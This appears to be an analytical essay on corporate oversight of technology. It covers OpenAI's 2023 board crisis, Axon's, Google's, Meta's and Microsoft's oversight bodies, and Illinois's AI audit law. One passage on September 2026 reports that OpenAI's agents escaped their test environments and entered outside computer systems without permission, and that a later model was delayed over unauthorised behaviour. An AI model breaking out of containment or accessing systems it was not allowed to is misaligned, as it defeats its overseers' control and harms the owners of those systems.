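Four directors are too few to show whether a career in building explains who stayed, and they differed in too many other ways. Sutskever was an employee who had to work with the people he had angered, and he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal by Monday. D'Angelo took part in the negotiations, and the departing directors had an obvious reason to want one of the four to remain. Toner had published a paper in October that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously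 inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported asking her to leave. Any of these facts could explain who stayed at least as well.

The quarrel over Toner's paper gives some support to Gieryn's prediction that doubts about an overseer's competence appear after an unwelcome ruling. Before the dismissal, the known complaint about her concerned loyalty. Complaints that the directors were incapable of overseeing the company came afterwards. This evidence is weak because nobody surveyed the staff in October 2023, and engineers may have privately thought little of the board for years.

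Builders also started the effort to remove Altman. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. Murati gave Sutskever most of the screenshots for the case against Altman. The dismissal rested on complaints from two of the most senior technical people in the company, and Sutskever defended it to the staff on the day. This rules out the version of the credibility explanation in which the staff rejected the decision because only outsiders supported it.

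### Complete authority on paper

The board had almost complete formal power. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without notice or a meeting. No shareholder could vote the directors out, and Microsoft had no board seat. Legally, only the directors who had dismissed the chief executive could reverse the decision.

People outside the board could still make its decision worthless. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff and its use of Microsoft's computers, and by Monday the board controlled neither. Nadella testified that the directors could have ignored his suggestions about new board members. They could have, but if everyone who signed the letter had left, the board would have been overseeing about two dozen people.

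Nadella had less to fear from OpenAI's collapse than the directors did. When Elon Musk's lawyer asked about his remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", he said he had meant the technology. He said Microsoft would still have a position in AI if OpenAI fell apart, and added, "We have agency". He had also tried to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a rival, and told the court, "We wanted to hang on to the band".

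At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would contradict its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of her duties, though many people found it shocking. The nonprofit existed to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a company could conceivably be so dangerous that closing it would serve that purpose. Sutskever accepted that such extreme cases could exist, but in November 2023 his answer to whether destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission was "definitely" no.

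Toner's position had a practical weakness. If the employees moved to Microsoft, they would build much the same systems there without a nonprofit board to supervise them. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had a reason to give in. That is why the threat was so effective, and why it would have worked just as well against four distinguished engineers.

### A rushed case at second hand

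The directors explained the dismissal badly. Their public statement gave one general reason, and the staff and Shear both asked for evidence but did not get it. Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". He testified that he never received a specific explanation beyond the phrase about candour, according to GeekWire.

Sutskever gave the most damaging account of how the directors had prepared to dismiss Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, he testified that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him to write a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

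Much of Sutskever's memo repeated what Murati had told him. It included a claim that an earlier employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also named several possible witnesses but did not speak to them, because it "didn't occur" to him. He did not know whether the other directors had spoken to them. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

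The same problem affected the memo's most safety-related allegation, which concerned whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the internal board that reviewed releases, and what Altman had told Murati about this. Sutskever said in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also admitted that in 2023 he had thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed sending it there, but he had relied on second-hand information and had not really known. The allegation may still be true, but the directors had not established it well enough to withstand questioning by a hostile lawyer, let alone opposition from 700 angry colleagues.

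Sutskever called the process rushed, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Serving on boards teaches people skills, such as knowing when to hire investigators and whom to warn, that building neural networks does not. Sutskever's own mistakes show this, since he had worked with the staff for eight years and still expected them not to "feel strongly either way". WilmerHale similarly concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but too hastily, without making a full inquiry, warning important people or hearing Altman's side.

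The lawyer then asked Sutskever where Toner and McCauley lived, whether they came to meetings in person, how well they knew the company's operations, and whether he viewed them as experts in AI safety. He thought they had "some familiarity" with operations. The lawyers began to argue about relevance, and he never answered the question about safety expertise. That was a strange question to ask about a dismissal for lack of candour, because a director does not need to be a safety expert to notice that a chief executive has misled her.

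His testimony deserves some caution. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, one that had grown since he left, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He had also abandoned the decision within three days, which gave him a reason to remember it as badly made. But several of his answers make him look careless, and people seldom invent that kind of thing about themselves.

### The directors' reply

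In recorded video testimony shown to jurors in May 2026, Toner and McCauley answered the charge of incompetence. Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She said she was used to the board not being informed about things. ChatGPT was the most important product in OpenAI's history, so this example alone makes it hard to believe that the directors received the information they needed.

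McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including his resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said the nonprofit structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She was also worried because she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. After the dismissal, she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

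Altman denied trying to deceive the board. He told the court that he felt bad about "misunderstandings", that he and the directors had stopped trusting each other, and that they had disagreed sharply, KTVU reported. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

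The former directors' secrecy before the vote was reasonable. A board that depends on its chief executive for information cannot easily gather evidence against him, and telling more people would have increased the risk that he found out. Their silence afterwards is much harder to defend, because Altman already knew and the staff were asking for facts. The directors could have described two or three incidents in general terms without naming anyone. They may have been protecting Murati and other witnesses, or following legal advice, but as a result the only detailed account the staff heard was Altman's.

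### "He doesn't know AI"

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. In his lawsuit he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. At the trial in Oakland, California, the most direct attack on anyone's technical competence was against Musk. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that jurors heard he lacked the competence to oversee AI development.

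Brockman testified about Musk: "He knows rockets. He knows cars. He doesn't know AI." His main example was Musk's reaction to an early forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), Musk called it "stupid" and told the researchers that children on the internet could do better. Brockman thought Musk had missed the point of the demonstration and had never spent the time needed to become good at AI.

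This claim is much narrower than the one in Andreessen's manifesto or McCune's essay. Musk has built more large technology companies than almost anybody, but Brockman held that this did not qualify him to run an AI laboratory. Collins and Evans would agree, but by that standard many of the technology industry's favourite builders have no special authority over AI either. Brockman also had an interest in making Musk look unfit, because he was a defendant and had a stake in OpenAI that Musk's lawyer put at about $30 billion.

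Achiam's testimony complicates the picture of Musk as someone who simply failed to understand the technology. When Musk told the staff in 2018 that he was leaving to pursue human-level AI elsewhere, Achiam objected that racing to build it would be unsafe. Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a jackass-shaped trophy with a message telling him never to stop being a jackass for safety. In 2018, then, an employee could challenge a famous founder on safety and win his colleagues' approval, though Musk was already leaving and could do little to punish him.

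OpenAI's lawyers made a similar attack on David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side had paid to testify about how nonprofit boards work. One of them tried to discredit him by pointing out that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he did not need to know about AI to say what a nonprofit board's responsibilities are. He was right, at least about the questions he was there to answer. He thought, for example, that no board should accept a chief executive who skips a required safety review and lies about it, even if the model later turns out to be safe. That judgement depends on whether the allegations are true, not on how the model works.

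The trial did not settle whether the directors had been right that Altman misled them, though people sometimes cite the outcome as if it cleared him. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and decided only that Musk had missed the time limit of two to three years for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said that he would appeal.

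### Choosing the next directors

The trial also revealed that on 21 November 2023 Altman exchanged text messages with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, about possible directors for the board that would oversee him. They considered more than a dozen people. Most had run or helped to run large companies, including former executives of Airbnb, Netflix, Xerox and LinkedIn. Scott proposed himself, not very seriously, and Nadella disliked the message.

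Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had co-founded the software company VMware and led Google's cloud business. She was an outstanding builder by any ordinary definition. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to her and to the games executive Bing Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Microsoft gave more weight to candidates' business connections than to what they had built.

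Altman then proposed the board that took over. Smith worried that Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "so mercurial" and too great a risk. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked whether the others could too. Summers had built neither a technology nor a company, yet people who had just described their own models as the best in the world did not revolt over his appointment. They may not have cared who sat on the board as long as Altman returned.

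Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested as directors had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem, and that he wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". This was a fair description of the crisis, given the old board's stated reason, but the new directors would also have to oversee safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for more advanced AI, testified that she had been concerned because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. OpenAI dissolved both her team and its Superalignment team in 2024.

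The people who ended the dispute replaced a board that had acted against Altman with one that he, the departing directors and Microsoft could all tolerate, but they did not replace non-builders with builders. By May 2026 the nonprofit's board included a retired general, a former media executive, an infrastructure investor and the former head of a charitable foundation, and Altman had been back on it for two years. Nobody seems to have complained that the general had never trained a language model, but he also had not tried to dismiss the chief executive.

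### Why the decision fell

The power explanation has the best support. The directors held out from Friday to Monday against argument, pleading and bad publicity, and gave way only after Microsoft had offered jobs to the whole staff. Fortune concluded at the time that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute, and nothing in the later testimony contradicts this.

Murati's and Sutskever's actions are stronger evidence than the timing. They knew the case against Altman better than anyone because they had put it together, and both signed the letter, so ignorance of the evidence cannot explain their change of mind. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares. If so, he most likely signed because he thought the company was about to collapse, which the employees and Microsoft had the power to cause. He may also have come to doubt his memo by then.

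There is also plenty of evidence that the process was bad. The employees, Shear, Nadella, Sutskever and WilmerHale had different interests, but all found fault with how the directors had acted. It is uncertain whether a careful board would have won. With interviews, a written summary and a warning to Microsoft, the directors might have kept Murati on their side and persuaded a few hundred employees to wait. But the share sale and Altman's popularity would have been the same, and a longer inquiry would have given him more time to organise against it. Better preparation would probably have given the directors several more weeks and a stronger negotiating position, but not Altman's permanent removal.

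The case for builder credibility is the weakest of the three. A top-ranking builder helped make the decision, but it was still reversed, and the people who reversed it accepted an economist on the new board. Engineers with more respect for Toner and McCauley might have waited a few days before believing there had been a coup. But what hurt the directors most was their lack of experience running a board through a crisis, which most people who build AI also lack.

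### A committee that can say no to a release

OpenAI's current safety overseers have a narrower job and better technical credentials than the board that dismissed its chief executive. Zico Kolter joined the board in August 2024 and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. Terms published in 2025 confirmed that the committee can delay or halt a release. Holding back one model for a month threatens far fewer people than dismissing a popular chief executive, so the committee's decisions should be easier to accept regardless of who sits on it.

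Kolter's independence depends partly on which board he sits on. In May 2026 he sat only on the nonprofit's board, whose other seven members, including Altman, also made up the company's board. If the committee refused a release that the company badly wanted, Kolter would have to defend the refusal among colleagues who were also responsible for the company's business.

The clearest evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's own testimony that it had delayed releases. Testifying for OpenAI, he also told the jury that the company had not, in his experience, put profit before safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. The delays caused no public quarrel, perhaps because the engineers already agreed that the models needed more work.

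The events of September 2026 are just as hard to interpret. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the committee has the final say on new models, including the Astra model that OpenAI had deployed the week before. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped their test environments and entered outside computer systems without permission, and Kolter had not commented on this in public. If the report is right about the committee's authority, the committee allowed Astra's release, and it would be useful to know why.

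Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. NPR's report credited the concerns to the company's researchers and did not mention Kolter's committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also described the delay as OpenAI's own choice. The committee may have been involved privately, but this is not a known case of overseers stopping managers who wanted to go ahead. Altman was already calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

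Paul Christiano, who joined the committee that September, had a very strong technical record. At OpenAI he had helped to develop the standard method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", and did not ask readers to trust the company because he had joined it. It will be hard to hold the committee itself to that standard while its decisions stay private.

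## Other oversight bodies in technology firms that were overruled, bypassed or dissolved

OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive. The oversight bodies that Axon, Google, Meta and Microsoft set up had much less power, and people mostly remember them for their defeats. Their successes matter just as much here, because if overseers lose because they lack experience building technology, those who win should have more of it. The five questions about who decided, with what record and what powers, therefore apply to the decisions that stood as well as those that were overruled.

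### Axon and face recognition in 2019

Axon makes the Taser and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an outside ethics board to advise it on AI products. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including lawyers, people with careers in law enforcement, and a few technologists. One technologist, Ali Farhadi, was a computer vision researcher who had co-founded an AI company.

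Axon's AI Ethics Board had no formal power over products. Its job was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). But Axon had committed in writing to giving members information and consulting them early, and the members reported that it kept these commitments so carefully that its briefings took up much of their first meetings. They sent detailed questions to Axon's engineers and got detailed answers. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and offered another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, some of them because members had to sign confidentiality agreements.

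In that first report, the board advised Axon not to develop products that match faces against a database. Face recognition made more mistakes with women than with men, and more with people of colour than with white people. The board left open whether police cameras should ever have it, but first wanted far greater accuracy, equal performance across groups and evidence of real benefits. It also thought no place should adopt the technology without an open, democratic decision. Axon agreed the day the report came out, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff.

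Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for more than six years, which was a real success for an advisory board. Axon also gave up little by doing so. It had told the board that nobody at the company was working on face matching for a product. Its engineers were working on software that finds faces in footage so that police can hide them before releasing it, and the board strongly supported that. The board had therefore ruled out work that no team had started, so engineers had little reason to resent the decision. The members thought one of their main lessons was that a board should be involved early, because a company can still change a design before it has spent much on it.

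### The Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told its AI ethics board that it planned to build a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the proposal. The members began with the use they found most persuasive, which was against an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that situation often use guns instead, and a flying Taser might save the person's life. The members then designed a trial with every safeguard they wanted, including a lock that would stop the weapon from firing until a supervisor approved. In May 2022 eight of the twelve members voted against running even this trial.

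The four who voted yes thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. Most of the majority's reasons concerned the police. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and a study in Florida found that in an average year just under 1,100 previously fired officers were working for agencies in the state. The majority doubted that police agencies would keep to the safeguards once Axon sold the drones widely. Former police chiefs might have a good deal of insight into whether agencies would comply, while people who build drones have no special insight into it.

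Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its vote to Axon, the company's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. A gunman had just killed 21 children and teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and Axon told its members about the plan only shortly before the announcement. Axon's own commitments required it to consult them first. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, later told The Markup that he "begged Rick not to go public" without that consultation (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

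Nine members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June 2022. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. Only eight members had voted against letting police test armed drones, so at least one of the nine must have voted for the trial. That person evidently accepted the police trial but not the plan for schools or the way Axon had announced it.

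Smith did not attack the board members' careers that week, though he had strong reason to belittle the board. When a Reddit user asked what the board was for if Axon thought it knew better, he replied that it was independent and that its freedom to disagree was "sort of the point" (Corkill, 2022, *Taser's Own Ethics Board Condemns Plan For Drone Stun Guns In Schools*). After the resignations he came a little closer to questioning the members' competence, calling it unfortunate that they had left before Axon could address "their technical questions" (quoted in Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). This implied that they would have worried less if they had understood the product better.

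It would have been hard to say that the nine had no technical background, since they included Wael Abd-Almageed, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, and Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI. Several members also raised the good technical question of how a drone would reach a gunman inside a school. Axon later suggested that every door would need an opening for the drone to fly through.

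The members' resignations had more effect on Axon than their vote, and within days the company paused the project for further consultation. But by January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to win support for armed drones. Later that year Axon bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reported. The ethics board had disbanded by then, so its former members could only object from outside.

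The board had the same formal power in 2022 as in 2019 and a similar mix of members. The main difference was that the chief executive now badly wanted the product. Poor preparation does not explain the defeat very well, since the board had studied the idea for a year, considered the arguments in favour and even designed the trial it then opposed. Its slowness may have hurt it, because Axon had the board's vote but not its written reasons when Smith made his announcement.

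### Axon's return to face recognition

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Rick Smith (2025) called the test "early-stage field research" and not a launch. He argued that the technology had become significantly more accurate, that the rules for using it were clearer and that police still wanted it. He promised that a person would check every match and that Axon would set the system to miss some wanted people rather than flag the wrong people.

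The 2019 advice applied only until the technology improved, so the test does not clearly contradict it. But the board had asked for equal accuracy across races and genders, and Smith gave no figures on that. The board had also planned to reconsider the question itself. Smith wrote that "we said no" in 2019, but he did not mention the board, which had asked Axon to do so. He did mention the newer Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, whose "insights" he said Axon was using.

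The Daily Herald reported that Friedman thought Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Alberta's privacy commissioner objected on legal grounds, which did not depend on who sat on Axon's council. She said the police had started the trial without the approval they needed from her, which the police disputed, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

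In October 2026 Axon announced a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of its earlier models (Axon, 2026). The announcement covers scanning driving licences and detecting when an encounter is turning into a conflict, but does not mention face recognition. In it, Axon says that its council is independent and guides product design, but does not claim that the council can stop a product.

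### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and ended it on 4 April. Walker (2019) introduced it in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* as an addition to the company's internal reviews. Its eight members included economists, philosophers, policymakers and technologists. They were supposed to meet four times a year and write reports on Google's AI projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. They had no veto, and the council ended before they had decided or explained anything.

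Most of the anger concerned Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In an open letter reported by Fortune (2019), Google employees called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed a petition to remove her, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019). They objected to her beliefs rather than her lack of experience in building AI.

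The other disputed appointee, Dyan Gibbens, was the chief executive of Trumbull, a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry. She was a builder by almost any definition, so the objection to her is even clearer evidence that the dispute was not about whether appointees had built things. Her critics disliked what she built, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against Google's work on AI for military drone footage.

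The employees wanted overseers who shared certain values with them, which is a kind of membership claim. This is reasonable when the overseers' job is to give ethical advice, though it would leave a council with few people who could tell the staff something unwelcome. Gieryn's prediction does not fit the order of events either, because the employees objected before there was any ruling to dislike.

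This was less clearly a victory for organised staff than the OpenAI revolt. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed their letter, while the Google petitioners were a small minority of the roughly 100,000 people its parent company employed in early 2019. They asked Google to drop one council member and did not threaten the company's survival. Google chose to end the whole council, which was easy to abolish because it had not yet given any advice. Time reported Google's explanation that the council could not work as planned "in the current environment" and that the company was going back "to the drawing board".

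### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board that can give it orders only on a narrow range of matters. Since 2020 the Board has heard appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Its members include academics, media veterans and people from civil society groups, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Hardly any have built software. The Board publishes its reasons for each ruling, and Meta must carry the ruling out, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Meta may reject the changes the Board recommends to its general rules.

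In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board used both its power to order and its power to recommend in a case about Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. He had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta had left up. The Board ordered Meta to take the video down, and Meta did. The Board also recommended that Meta suspend his accounts for six months, and Meta refused. The same people made the order and the recommendation about the same video, so their backgrounds cannot explain why Meta accepted one and not the other.

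Meta may comply with the Board's binding decisions partly because they tend to have little effect on its business, and not only because they are binding. Removing one video makes almost no difference to Meta, whereas suspending a head of government can lose the company access to a country. Meta might resist much harder if the Board could make binding changes to the rules for everyone. When it agreed to the arrangement, Meta knew that a single post would usually matter little to it.

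In January 2025 Meta changed many of its content rules, which it could do without the Oversight Board's agreement. It began allowing users to call gay people mentally ill and women "household objects or property", and stopped scanning proactively for less serious violations. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the earlier approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". The company gave no examples of overreach and no error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). In April the Board criticised the overhaul and made 17 recommendations, including better enforcement of the policies on bullying and harassment.

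Zuckerberg defended the changes by citing free speech and errors. He did not argue that the Board's members were unfit to judge his products because they had never built a social network, although most of them had not. He did not need that argument because Meta can rewrite the policies that the Board applies to future posts, even though nobody outside Meta can reverse the Board's ruling on a post.

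Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations and had committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That is about 260 recommendations, but the total includes those Meta agreed only to explore. Board members who want to see results may also avoid recommending things that Meta is sure to refuse. Dawn reported that the members admitted to some frustrations when they reviewed their first five years.

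The Board also depends on Meta for funding. Reuters (2026) reported that in May 2026 Meta committed enough money to keep the Board running through 2028. Two years earlier, Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. The money goes into a trust, so Meta cannot punish a ruling by immediately stopping pay, but it could decline to renew the funding.

The members still seem willing to criticise Meta. In June 2026 they questioned whether its process for banning accounts was fair (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In an October statement on elections, the co-chairs criticised Meta for wrongly acting against an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States, and for restricting accounts linked to President Lula during Brazil's election campaign (Oversight Board, 2026). The Board asked why these accounts were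 not in Meta's programme that gives important accounts an extra human check before the company acts against them (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026). The members did not write any of the software, but they have had six years to acquire the close knowledge of Meta's moderation that such a question requires.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

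Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, during layoffs that affected 10,000 people across the company. The team had about 30 members at its largest in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product designers put the company's AI principles into practice, and invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. Shortly before the closure, the team was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products.

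A reorganisation in October 2022 had cut Microsoft's AI ethics and society team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told members that leaders wanted to move quickly, and mentioned pressure from the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Most of the team would go to other units. When some members asked him to reconsider, he said he did not think he could because "the pressures remain the same", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*.

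When Microsoft closed one of its responsible AI teams, it said publicly that the work had moved. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, quotes the company praising the team's "trailblazing work" and saying that people in the product teams were now accountable for its AI principles. Microsoft also kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. But current and former employees said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that the closure left nobody whose full-time job was to connect those rules to product design.

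The company's reason is plausible because staff who sit with a product team can give advice from the design stage onwards, as the ethics staff in Ali's study wanted to. Whether the move preserved oversight depends on what those staff can do when they disagree with a launch date. If they were like the product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, they needed support from their superiors, which may have been scarce while Microsoft's leaders were pushing for speed.

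Neither Microsoft's public statements nor Montgomery's reported remarks include the criticism that the team had not built anything. Some of its members were engineers, but Microsoft still removed the team. The team is not known to have tried to block any product launch, so Microsoft did not have to overrule it first. The decision partly matches the builders' position, because it gave responsibility for ethics to the people who make the products. Microsoft presented this change as a sign that the team had succeeded.

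### The cases side by side

| Body and decision | What the overseers had built | Formal power | How they explained it | Who could reverse it | Outcome | Did anyone object that they had not built anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023: dismissed the chief executive | Mixed: a leading AI scientist, a company founder, a technology entrepreneur and a policy researcher | Full legal control | One brief, general statement | Legally, only the board | Staff and Microsoft forced a reversal within a week | Not in the staff letter, which called the directors incapable because of how they had acted |
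| Axon's ethics board, 2019: no face matching on body cameras | A few technologists among lawyers and police | Advice only | Public report with conditions | Axon | Stood until the Edmonton test of 2025 | No |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022: no trial of Taser drones | Similar, including an engineering professor | Advice, plus a promise that Axon would consult it | Had not yet given its reasons | Axon | Axon bypassed the board, nine members resigned and Axon paused | No, though the chief executive spoke of "technical questions" |
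| Google's council, 2019: no decision | Mixed, including the head of a defence technology company | Advice only | Nothing to explain | Google | Google ended it after nine days | No; critics objected to one member's views and another's defence work |
| Meta's Oversight Board: rulings on posts | Hardly any software | Binding | Published reasons | Nobody, for that post | Meta complies | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board: recommendations on policy | The same people | Advice only | Published reasons | Meta | Mixed | No |
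| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team: no known veto | Some engineers, alongside designers and philosophers | Advice and tools | Directly to product teams | Microsoft's managers | Microsoft closed it in 2023 | No |

The overseers' experience of building things does not explain the outcomes. Microsoft disbanded an oversight team of engineers, while Meta carries out orders about posts from a Board with hardly any engineers. Binding power explains the outcomes better, although OpenAI's directors had more of it than any of the other overseers and still lost. The outcome seems to depend on whether the overseers' opponents could ignore a decision without consequence or make it too damaging to keep. This is only a rough pattern, because there are so few cases and the firms are so different.

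More surprisingly, almost nobody, even when angry, objected that the overseers had never built anything. Executives may have said so in private, since companies choose their public words carefully and nobody has published a year of Axon's internal messages. A simpler explanation is that a firm has no need to discredit advisers it can ignore, and attacking them would only draw attention to their advice. If that is right, we should expect the objection mainly where overseers have the power to stop something, or where somebody proposes to give them that power. McCune's complaint about inexperienced regulators fits this, because regulators can stop a product by law.

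### The audits that Illinois will require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the developer is complying with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also regulate these developers but don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

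The law requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", which includes technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI, but it doesn't require auditors to be builders. Someone could acquire that expertise by testing other people's models for years without training one. A famous engineer who had never studied how models fail might not qualify.

The Illinois law also excludes auditors who have a stake in the company. Before the bill became law, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explained that an auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and that the fee may not depend on the result. This is the opposite of the stakes claim. It also differs from American aviation, where Downer found that the regulator delegated most of its checking to engineers employed by the manufacturers.

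Auditors will have a legal right to information, whereas Axon's board had access only by agreement. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give auditors everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. The law also has rules on publishing the audit reports, so a developer could not simply withhold findings it disliked.

The auditors will judge whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. They cannot halt a release, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Much of the law concerns the safety plan that each developer writes for itself, so a company that promised little and kept its promises might well pass. The developer also picks and pays the auditor. Financial auditing has long had the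 same weakness. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books while earning even more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. The Illinois bill's limit on financial ties seems to rule out that arrangement, but auditors would probably still want to be rehired.

Nobody yet knows who will do the audits. The delay until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Many who already have that expertise work for the developers and own shares in them, so they would have to give up their jobs and shares before they could audit those companies.

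## When engineers and scientists themselves raised the alarm

If experience building technology makes a person's safety judgements more credible, a firm should listen most carefully when its own engineers tell it to stop. Engineers and scientists have given such warnings in several well-documented cases. Official inquiries took sworn evidence on some of them, so we know a good deal about what the engineers knew, who overruled them and why.

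### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol made for NASA, the US space agency. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers had advised against the launch because the forecast for launch time was 26°F (-3°C), and they feared that cold, stiff rubber would not seal the joint quickly enough. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the seals, compared using cold O-rings to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

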